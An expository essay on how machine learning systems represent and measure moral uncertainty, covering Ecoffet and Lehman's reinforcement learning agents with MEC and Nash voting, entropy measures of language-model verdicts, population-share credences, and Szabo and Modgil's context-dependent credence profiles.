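# Representing and measuring moral uncertainty in machine learning systems

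## What moral uncertainty is and where a machine can hold it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right, or about which ethical theory is correct, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles in the modern philosophical literature that discuss at length how to act under it. Machine learning researchers have since taken up moral uncertainty in two ways. Some build agents that carry explicit degrees of belief in several ethical theories. Others put moral dilemmas to language models and measure how much doubt the answers show. The two groups often use the term "moral uncertainty" for different quantities.

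The trolley problem illustrates the difference between moral and factual doubt. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will hit one person. If the bystander doesn't know whether the switch works, or whether the five will jump clear, the doubt is factual, and a closer look at the track might settle it. Now suppose the bystander knows that the switch works and that nobody will get away. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, throws the switch. A deontologist, who judges actions by whether they keep to certain rules, may refuse, reasoning that throwing the switch causes a harm while doing nothing only fails to prevent one. A bystander who finds both views plausible is still left with a moral doubt about what to do, which inspecting the track can't resolve.

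### Credence and choiceworthiness

A credence is a degree of belief in an ethical theory. It lies between 0 and 1, and the credences over all the theories in play sum to 1, so the bystander might hold 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Choiceworthiness measures how good a choice an action is according to one theory; MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. Some theories supply only a ranking. Where a theory supplies quantities, one can write them down, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, did for a trolley heading towards X people:

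| | Divert the trolley (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The two rows do not necessarily share a unit, though they look as if they do. Multiplying the deontological row by a thousand does not change the preferences that row describes on its own, but it can change the decision reached by adding the rows together. This sensitivity to scale is the main difficulty for any rule that combines theories.

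### How a learning agent represents a choice

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action. In Ecoffet and Lehman's work, the state is the positions of the agent, trolley and people on a small grid, and an action might be moving one square. The agent normally receives a reward after each action, which is a number that the designer's code assigns to what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

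Rewards often come late. A step towards the switch harms nobody; what counts is where it leads. The Q-value of an action in a state captures this: it is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy from then on. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with a choiceworthiness function W for each theory i, so that every theory gets its own Q-value:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], starting from state s and action a

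Here E is the expected value, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later terms. The paper's short experiments use γ = 1, so nothing shrinks. The later actions follow the agent's actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories, rather than the policy that theory i would favor on its own.

When five people are on the track and the agent has its last chance to reach the switch, stepping onto it has a Q-value of −1 under both theories. Staying away has a Q-value of −5 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. The whole moral conflict is now about whether to move one square. Philosophers had mostly written about choices between complete options, which a robot never gets to make.

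### How a language model's answers become probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely token. Getting the same verdict a hundred times at temperature 0 therefore doesn't show how close the second most likely verdict was.

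Many different token sequences can express the same choice. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that express it. There are too many sequences to list, and several commercial providers did not give out token probabilities, so the paper estimates the probability by sampling replies at temperature 1, sorting them by action and counting them.

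Entropy turns the resulting probabilities into a single measure of spread. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split, p = 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. At 0.6 it is still 0.97 bits, so entropy is almost the same for a mild leaning as for no leaning. It also does not show direction, since a model that refuses with probability 0.9 gets the same score as one that agrees with that probability.

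A base model has only learned to predict text, so the probability it assigns to a verdict is roughly an estimate of how the text would continue. That probability may therefore reflect some of the disagreement among the people who wrote the training data. Post-training then tunes the model into an assistant, usually with example replies and ratings of its output. After this tuning, the probability also depends on what the developer rewarded.

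### Four quantities under one name

The simplest case is an agent whose designer writes credences into it. Ecoffet and Lehman treat these credences as fixed inputs, which might come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders, and leave for future work whether an agent could revise them from experience. The uncertainty is the designer's, and the agent only stores it as a setting. A credence of 0.6 is easy to read off, but reading it doesn't show whether it was a sensible value.

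The probabilities a language model gives to answers have to be measured, and measuring them does not reveal their cause. A split between two actions may mean that the dilemma is hard or that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Among the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues surveyed in 2023, some spread their probability even over clear-cut cases because their replies changed with the wording of the question. These are also probabilities of actions, so a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, or in anything else, can't be inferred from a model diverting the trolley in 60% of samples.

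A model can state doubt in words, but developers train it to do so. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy are a breach of honesty. The constitution also lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off. The presence of balance in an answer is therefore partly evidence of how the model was configured. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also cites earlier research in which language models conveyed their uncertainty poorly, both through hedging and through confidence scores.

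Disagreement among the people whose judgments a model learned is a fact about those people, and researchers can estimate it by asking people for their judgments. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) takes 56 of its 78 dilemmas from a dataset with 17,290 human responses, about 309 for each dilemma. But an even split doesn't show that any respondent is unsure, since it could come from two groups that are each certain. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares human and model choices between two patients, therefore separates disagreement among respondents from hesitation within one respondent.

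Different measures of moral uncertainty can give different results for the same dilemma. In one scenario that Scherrer and colleagues class as highly ambiguous, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can assist or refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked whether people disagree about this case answers yes with probability 0.99, an entropy of 0.08 bits. When made to choose, it refuses with probability 0.97 (0.19 bits), while human respondents split 55 to 45 (0.99 bits). Its free reply opens by granting that there is no easy answer, but doesn't attach a credence to any ethical theory. A researcher who scores the wording of the reply will report a good deal of moral uncertainty, while one who counts the choices will report almost none. The model's near-certainty that the question is contested is a correct factual belief about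 people.

Published results suggest the same gap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) put moral and subjective scenarios to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, six times each. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue. All four models were generally consistent across the repeats, though o3 somewhat less so. This shows that the models gave steady answers to questions on which people differ, but little more. The prompt forbade neutrality, so the models could not state doubt. Six repeats is also a small sample. A model that picks one option with probability 0.9 will give six identical answers about 53% of the time.

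A counterargument can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. For example, a model may rate an action 5 on a seven-point scale both before and after the counterargument, while the probabilities of neighboring ratings change. *Beyond Sycophancy* tracks both these shifts and overt changes of answer in eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why anyone wants a machine to be uncertain

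Ecoffet and Lehman hope that moral uncertainty will restrain an agent. An agent that maximizes the values of one theory will do so in every situation, even when nearly everyone would regard the result as monstrous. If the agent also gives some weight to a second theory, it can reject an action that is bad enough under the second theory. Their experiments illustrate this in small grid worlds with two theories and handwritten choiceworthiness values, which are far simpler than the situations a household robot would face. The hope also depends on how the agent combines its theories. Under some rules, a theory with a tiny credence and enormous values could cause the extreme action instead of preventing it.

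Similarly, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* argues that some uncertainty about norms is worth keeping in language models, because human values change, social norms conflict, and abstract principles are hard to translate into behavior.

Respect for reasonable disagreement is a separate motive. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should doubt their own moral views because ethics is difficult and bias is easy to miss, because equally intelligent and reflective people disagree, and because people are overconfident in general. They cite psychological research in which subjects who called themselves 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. The questions in that research had checkable answers, so applying the result to ethics is an extrapolation. MacAskill and colleagues more or less admit this when they note that nobody can count how often a fundamental moral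 belief turns out false. Still, it would be odd if people judged their own reliability well only in ethics.

These grounds apply primarily to human thinkers, and they apply to a machine through the people who build it. A developer who isn't sure which moral theory is right has a reason not to build an agent that acts as if one were certainly right. Anthropic lists good judgment under "moral uncertainty and disagreement" among its aims for Claude. Its constitution adds that Claude talks with a very large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This consideration has little to do with credences, and it would favor a balanced reply even from a model whose moral views were all correct.

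### Is there a rule for acting on moral doubt?

Giving an agent moral credences presupposes that moral doubt should affect what the agent does. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that it should. He defends normative externalism, the view that the most important norms for guiding and judging action are external to the agent. If diverting the trolley is right, the bystander ought to divert it, whether her credence that this is right is 0.9 or 0.1. On this view "there is no wrong of moral recklessness". Weatherson adds that people who try to avoid such recklessness would need an unattractive motive, because they would be caring about rightness as such when they should care about the people on the track.

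MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne all of it yields 50 units of welfare, giving Charlotte all of it yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts fully. If it counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49; if it counts fully, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but either alternative risks a grave wrong, and most readers will feel that Susan ought to split it. That "ought" can't come from either view, because both reject splitting. The case is a good one, but it relies on an analogy with a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and picks the safe drug, and Weatherson spends most of his paper resisting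 this sort of analogy.

Christian Tarsney's dissertation *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), which defends a moderate form of hedging between theories, describes another objection, from philosophers who accept that moral beliefs matter but think people should simply follow the theory they find most probable. Someone who doubts the moral theories can also doubt the rule for handling that doubt, then the rule for handling this second doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues reply that no human is uncertain at infinitely many levels at once, so each person will have some level at which they are not in doubt and can follow the rule. They concede that every such rule applies even to people who reject it, including the rule that people should deal with moral uncertainty however they see fit.

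In an artificial agent, the regress ends at the last rule the programmer writes. That rule isn't neutral, because a programmer with different views on how to handle moral uncertainty would have chosen another. Weatherson's objection, if it succeeds, applies to agents of this kind, whose credences exist only to guide action. It doesn't apply to measuring language models, because how a model divides its probability between assisting and refusing is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone should act on it.

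## Choosing the ethical theories and setting the credences

A designer who wants an agent to take an ethical theory into account has to write the theory as a choiceworthiness function, which assigns a number t(a) to each action a (notation from *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil, 2025). For utilitarianism, the designer needs a measure of well-being and a forecast of how each action will affect it. Deontology begins with rules, so the simplest approach is to list the forbidden acts and attach a penalty to each.

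### What a penalty leaves out

If a designer represents a moral prohibition as a finite penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose that breaking a rule against killing would save n lives on balance. The act is worth n under utilitarianism and −100 under deontology, and refraining is worth 0 under both. The standard way to combine the theories is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which means choosing the action with the highest credence-weighted sum. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, breaking the rule scores 0.6n − 40, so the agent will kill once n reaches 67. A deontologist who thinks killing is always wrong would reject any such threshold. A larger penalty only raises the threshold. An infinite penalty removes it, but leads to an extreme form of fanaticism, in which the rule determines the choice in every case it applies to, even if the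 designer gives deontology a credence of one in a million.

A penalty for killing also differs from a rule against it, because a reinforcement learning agent sums choiceworthiness over time. The agent will kill once today to avoid killing twice tomorrow, whereas most people who accept the rule take it to forbid today's killing even then. The agent also treats a one percent risk of killing as a hundredth of a killing. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, pointed out more generally that many moral theories state that one should not always maximize expected utility, so nobody can simply plug them into a procedure that does.

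Szabo and Modgil use numerical theories, but they accept that utility functions cannot properly represent deontology, because the numbers omit why an act is wrong. *Rationality and Moral Risk* argues that these reasons, and the metaethical claims that support each theory's values, should affect how people compare and combine theories. An agent that stores only the values can't take these reasons or claims into account.

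### The list of theories

The list of theories can matter as much as the credences. Leaving a theory out in effect gives it a credence of 0, while splitting a theory into variants can raise its total credence. Suppose a designer has no reason to favor one theory over another, so she gives them all equal credence. If she lists utilitarianism and deontology, each gets 0.5. If she lists deontology and three kinds of utilitarianism, each gets 0.25 and the utilitarian family gets 0.75, although she has learned nothing new about ethics. The three kinds might be act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences; rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would promote the most well-being if people generally followed them; and two-level utilitarianism, which relies on rules in ordinary cases and calculates consequences where no rule fits. She could divide the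 credence among families first, but then she has to decide what counts as a family, and rule utilitarianism will often agree with deontology against act utilitarianism.

### Where the credences come from

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) restates his two reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and when the disagreement is wide, a judgment based on any single theory is unlikely to be right. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because rival theories agree about most everyday choices. An agent with the wrong theory might still do the right thing most of the time, and an agent with a mixture of wrong theories might do no better.

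Bogosian adopted a framework from MacAskill that treats moral uncertainty as a vote among theories. The framework is based on the credence-weighted sum described above, with extensions for different types of theory. In the same year, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied moral uncertainty to driverless cars in a book chapter. Szabo and Modgil list both the chapter and Bogosian's paper among works that use moral uncertainty to aggregate the values of different groups in society. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Bogosian as having earlier linked moral uncertainty to machine learning, and describe their own agents as the first concrete implementation.

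All of these proposals need credences, and the easiest source is the designer's own judgment. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) warns that if a machine has no explicit ethical theory, people depend on its designer to make it benign, which may be impossible in many situations. Credences set by hand still depend on the designer, but other people can read them and object. Some philosophers doubt that moral claims can have intermediate probabilities. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* treats this as one of the three most serious worries about handling moral doubt like factual doubt.

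A survey draws on more people's judgment, but few respondents could say which ethical theory they hold, so researchers tend to ask about specific cases. The Moral Machine experiment, for instance, collected choices about moral dilemmas from 1.3 million people. Someone then has to decide which theory each choice supports, and the choices are ambiguous. Szabo and Modgil note that people faced with a trolley problem often object that they know nothing about the five people or the one person at risk. Someone who refuses to divert the trolley could be following a rule against killing or reacting to this lack of information.

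### Estimating moral outlooks from choices

Statistical estimation avoids sorting the answers by hand. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) uses data from a 2017 experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each supported or opposed 16 proposed transport policies, giving 1,584 choices in all. Each policy would raise or lower vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and traffic deaths by 5 a year.

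The paper fits a latent class model to these choices. Such a model assumes that the population contains a few groups, that the members of a group share the same weights, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs where. The utility of a policy to group t is a weighted sum of its effects:

Vₜ = β_tax · tax + β_time · time + β_injuries · injuries + β_deaths · deaths

Each effect is +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. Higher utility makes support more likely without making it certain. The estimation then finds the group sizes and weights that make the observed choices most probable. Martinho and colleagues settled on three groups:

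| Group | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

The first group cares about lower taxes, and none of its other weights is statistically significant at the usual level. Taken at face value, its weights mean that a tax cut of about 66 euros would make up for five more deaths a year. The second group wants every outcome to improve, especially the number of injuries, and the third mainly wants a shorter commute.

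The statistical criterion that the paper calculates, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity, was still improving at four groups, but Martinho and colleagues considered four or more too many to interpret, so the number of groups partly reflects their judgment. It is also debatable whether these groups have different moralities. The paper infers moral outlooks from the weights because the choices affect people's well-being, but the questionnaire told respondents that the tax and travel time changes would apply to them too, so the weights mix moral views with self-interest. And because utility is a weighted sum of consequences, the model cannot represent a group that holds an absolute rule. The designer therefore still limits which theories can appear by choosing the formula. Martinho and colleagues accept that the formula suits a consequentialist view, and suggest trying others, including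 one with an aversion to taboo trade-offs.

To see whether the groups mattered, they compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for society. One used a single set of weights estimated for everybody. The other calculated each group's utility, multiplied it by the group's share and added the results. The two systems ranked the original 16 policies in the same order. Given 5,000 random pairs of policies with effects of intermediate size, they disagreed on 85 (1.7%), and both systems rated the two policies in each of those pairs as nearly equal.

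Algebra explains the small difference. A weighted average of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the system with three groups behaves like a system with one group and averaged weights. Calculated from the utilities listed in the paper, the averaged weights are about −1.20 for tax, −0.60 for time, −1.43 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths. The single-group weights are nearly proportional to these, at −0.98, −0.52, −1.11 and −0.79. The "morally uncertain" system never delays a choice or requests help, and an observer who saw only its choices couldn't tell that it contained three groups.

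The averaging also gives some groups more influence than their share, because the size of the weights in this kind of model depends partly on how consistently people choose. A group that answers erratically gets smaller weights and therefore less influence. Martinho and colleagues believe the three-group system should generally be preferred because it explains the choices better, though they grant that the question has no clear-cut answer. However, explaining commuters' choices better does not establish what would be right.

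### Population shares and the probability of truth

Martinho and colleagues replace the degree of belief in a theory with the share of the population that holds it, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen person holds it. They call this congruent with the original idea because both kinds of number lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 across theories. But parties' vote shares have the same properties without being degrees of belief. A theory's share would also fall if half its supporters emigrated, even though their leaving is not evidence against the theory.

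Shares also don't measure how unsure people are. Suppose everyone in a town has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. If asked in a survey which theory they find most plausible, they will all name utilitarianism, so its share will be 1. A machine that uses the shares as its credences will then have no moral uncertainty, even though every resident has some.

Widespread belief in a theory may be evidence for it, but the share of people who believe it still isn't the right credence. Suppose 100 people choose between two theories that start out equally likely, each person independently has a 55% chance of picking the true one, and 60 pick the first. The probability that the first theory is true is then about 98%. If the 60 had all copied the same teacher, the probability would be far lower, but there would still be no reason to expect it to be 60%.

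The democratic reply, which gives up the claim about truth, is that a machine making choices for many people should reflect the range of their values. A group's share then measures how much say it is entitled to. Szabo and Modgil mostly use "credence" this way, as a proxy for the proportion of people who favor each theory. Newberry and Ord (2021) provide a partial precedent in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Their parliament is a metaphor for one person's beliefs, whereas in the democratic version the delegates represent actual citizens.

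This is a reasonable answer to a different question, and it raises political problems. Somebody has to decide whose views count, and the Dutch sample consisted of car commuters, although traffic also injures cyclists and pedestrians. A majority with cruel values would also have the most influence, and the method provides no grounds for saying that the majority is wrong.

Using population shares as credences also makes it unclear why the machine should add up utilities. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to pick the best compromise between three groups. In one scenario, where the groups are of equal size, the first proposal lowers the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and by 101 dollars for each of the others, while the second lowers it by 51 dollars for everyone. Adding the benefits, as MEC would with group sizes in place of credences,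 favors the first proposal by 203 to 153. Multiplying them (the Nash product) favors the second by 132,651 to 10,201. Where the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the option with the higher product. The scenarios concerned the division of benefits, though, and the product needs positive numbers, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to theories that assign penalties. Still, anyone who defends population shares as fair also needs to defend adding utilities as fair.

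### Credences that vary by action

Surveys and choice experiments describe simplified cases, and Szabo and Modgil argue that the resulting credences may not suit the situation in which a machine has to act. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can fight only one of two fires. One threatens insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the other threatens an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so its utilitarian calculation favors saving the insulin. Its one deontological rule, to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, favors saving the patient. But the robot has little time and a weak processor, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon.

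Szabo and Modgil express this unreliability as a contextual feature, a number g(a, t) above 0 and up to 1 that discounts theory t when it evaluates action a. Their first method multiplies the original credence by all such features and rescales:

cₐ(t) = α · g₁(a, t) · … · gₘ(a, t) · c(t)

The factor α makes the credences for each action sum to 1. Suppose the robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and limited computing power gives a discount factor of 0.1 to the utilitarian evaluation of the left room only. For that room the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. These separate sets of credences for each action form a credence profile. A second, more cautious method takes the smallest of the features and the original credence instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for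 the left room after rescaling.

Rules can give bad results in situations their writers didn't anticipate. A ban on vehicles in a park might keep out an ambulance, and a robot with a rule against letting anyone come to harm might interrupt an emergency tracheostomy. Szabo and Modgil would lower the credence of the rule-based theory in unfamiliar situations, and that of utilitarianism when long-run consequences are hard to foresee. An agent that did this in the field would need to accept new credences without retraining.

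In the basic example, the discount doesn't change the decision. The left room is worth 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room is worth 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. The right room scores 1.2 whichever method the robot uses. The left room scores 0.2 under the cautious method and 0.6 with no discount.

A variant produces a stranger result. The robot now combines act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, and two-level utilitarianism, with 0.4. The left room is worth 1 under the first theory and 4 under the second, and the right room is worth 0 and 3, so both theories favor the left. This time the robot's processor is so weak that every calculation of consequences gets a discount of 0.1. The only evaluation to escape is the two-level theory's verdict on the right room, because it rests on a simple rule to save lives. After rescaling:

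| | Act utilitarianism (credence × value) | Two-level utilitarianism (credence × value) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, insulin | 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 × 4 | 2.2 |
| Right room, patient | 0.13 × 0 | 0.87 × 3 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does.

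Szabo and Modgil prove that the reversal in the example can occur with any two theories that both rank b above a, provided the first theory's value for a is higher than the second theory's value for b. In the example, a is the right room, worth 3 under the two-level theory, and b is the left room, worth 1 under act utilitarianism. If the profile puts nearly all the credence for a on the first theory and nearly all the credence for b on the second, the totals approach 3 and 1, and a scores higher. Given suitable features, both discounting methods can turn any starting credences into any profile, so some context will always produce the reversal.

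They interpret the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The best-known example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men had the higher overall admission rate although four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy department admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and a hard one admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If four fifths of the women apply to the hard department and four fifths of the men to the easy one, 40% of women and 60% of men get in overall. In the robot's case, the rooms correspond to women and men, the theories to departments, and the credences to the proportions applying to each. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation exposes the limits of methods that ignore context and is not itself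 a defect.

The comparison with Berkeley supports them less than they suggest. The departmental rates there were a better guide to how the university treated applicants than the pooled rate, which was misleading. By analogy, the robot should trust the agreement between its theories and go left. A better defense is that both theories favor the left room because of the same poor forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But a poor forecast is a factual problem, and the robot could allow for it by lowering the value of the insulin under both theories. If the forecast is bad enough, both theories will then favor the patient and the paradox disappears.

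The reversal also depends on each theory's zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0. The difference between the rooms stays the same, so with ordinary credences MEC would make the same choice as before. With the credence profile, however, the rooms now score 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. Anyone who uses credence profiles therefore has to explain what a choiceworthiness of zero means for each theory, which most designers have never had to do.

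Szabo and Modgil present the framework as a starting point. They don't claim that people adjust their credences by either method, or that agents should, and the discounts in their examples are illustrative. They also suggest that an assistant could learn credences by talking with its user. In their example, Sally prefers a holiday in Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she used to favor places with better-value hotels, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a higher credence in a consequentialist argument, but Sally may just care more about carbon than about hotels on this trip, without changing her mind about which ethical theory is true.

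## Training an agent that divides its say among theories

After choosing theories and assigning credences to them, a designer still has to combine the theories' verdicts into a single action. Ecoffet and Lehman published the first reinforcement learning algorithms for doing this in 2021. They started with the obvious method, MEC, but found that it fails when the theories have no common scale, so they developed two voting methods to replace it.

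The test environments for these methods are small grid versions of the trolley problem. The trolley moves one square to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley takes the side track. Each training episode, or run from start to finish, uses a new value from 1 to 10 for X, the number of people on the main track. Some versions add a large man whom the agent can push in front of the trolley, a guard it must lie to before it can reach the man, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

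### Adding up the rewards

MEC needs no new algorithm. The designer gives an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a reward that is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. With the trolley values given earlier and a utilitarian credence of c, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −cX. With ten people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if c is above 0.1.

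Multiplying the deontological numbers by ten leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but it changes what the agent does. Diverting now scores −c − 10(1 − c), so the agent diverts only if c is above 10/19, or about 0.53. An agent with a utilitarian credence of 0.3 would save the ten people under the first version and let the trolley hit them under the second. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both versions and found the same kind of shift. They argue that neither version is correct, because utilitarianism counts people harmed, deontology measures how far the agent caused the harm, and nobody knows how to convert between them.

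*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines how the same sensitivity lets a theory with huge numbers and a tiny credence determine the agent's choices. The problem here arises even with moderate numbers and substantial credences.

Ecoffet and Lehman use MEC only for theories that share a unit, such as two kinds of utilitarianism that measure well-being the same way. The agent first merges these into one "virtual" theory, then uses a voting method to resolve disagreements between that theory and the rest. If a theory only ranks actions, the Borda count can supply numbers by scoring each action by how many others it beats. None of the experiments needed this, because both theories came with numbers.

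### Proportional say and its price

The voting methods follow the principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman make this principle partly precise by imagining an electorate in which each theory's share of the voters equals its credence. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory. The agent then multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence.

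Whether credence multiplies a theory's votes or its voting budget can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose that a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and that utilitarianism has a credence and a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can cast a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, for diverting the trolley, and deontology a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, against, so the agent diverts it. If deontology is then split into two variants with a credence of 0.2 each, each variant can cast a vote of √0.2. Their votes total 0.89, so the agent does nothing, even though no theory's position on the trolley has changed. If credence multiplies the votes instead, the two variants together cast the same vote as the undivided theory, so Ecoffet and Lehman chose that version. The decision can still change if a designer splits a theory and also gives the parts more credence in total.

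Any voting method faces a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Ecoffet and Lehman state three conditions that a good method should meet:

- Non-dictatorship: the outcome must not reflect only one theory, picked in advance.
- Pareto, the condition that credence profiles can violate: if every theory prefers action A to action B, the agent doesn't choose B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent chooses A over B, adding a third action doesn't make it choose B.

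Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting system that meets the Pareto and independence conditions must be a dictatorship. MEC meets both conditions without being a dictatorship, but only by assuming a common scale, which voters in Arrow's setting don't have. A designer who gives up the common scale therefore has to give up Pareto or independence too, in practice.

The agent could instead use a lottery, picking a theory at random with probability equal to its credence and taking the action that theory ranks highest. But if one theory rates three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another rates them at 100, 99 and 0, this lottery never selects the middle action, which is almost the best under both. More sophisticated lotteries can select it, but they share a worse problem, which is that repeated draws can let a very unlikely theory decide an irreversible action. Suppose the agent has a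 credence of 0.1% in a theory that is hostile to technology and favors shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at every step with these odds, it has a 63% chance of drawing that one at least once in a thousand steps.

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own sub-agent, a neural network trained to maximize total choiceworthiness according to that theory. At every step, each sub-agent casts a numerical vote for or against every available action. The agent multiplies each vote by the credence in that sub-agent's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The program then subtracts the sum of the absolute values of each sub-agent's votes from that sub-agent's budget. If the votes would exceed the remaining budget, the program scales them down to fit, and the sub-agent cannot vote again until the episode ends.

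The sub-agents train against each other, and the aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own voting. In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman give an example of a single step:

| | Do nothing | Switch | Cost | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (credence 0.2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.8) | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
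| Credence-weighted total | −0.2 | 0.4 | | | |

The agent switches. The sub-agent for theory 1 spent twice as much as its rival, lost anyway, and has little left for later steps.

The classic trolley problem has only one decision, so a sub-agent gains nothing by saving part of its budget. Each sub-agent spends its whole budget, and the theory with the higher credence wins. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in deontology and 0.49 in utilitarianism will therefore do nothing, however many people are in danger. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity.

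Putting two trolley problems into one episode without refilling the budgets made this difficulty less severe. The sub-agents had no information about how many people the second trolley would threaten, so they saved votes when the first trolley threatened few people, and the first decision came to depend partly on that number. A working robot would face many decisions in a row, which should help in the same way. Someone would still have to decide how often to refill the budgets, and a machine that runs all year has no natural point at which to do so.

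The double trolley problem has three outcomes:

| | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Deontology here treats pushing a man to his death as much worse than diverting a trolley. With ten people on the track, switching is nearly as good as pushing for a utilitarian, and it avoids the worst outcome for a deontologist. If the credences were close, most people would call switching a sensible compromise. Apart from minor artifacts, the Nash voting agent never chose to switch. The theory with the higher credence could always outvote the other, so its sub-agent gained nothing by voting for its second choice.

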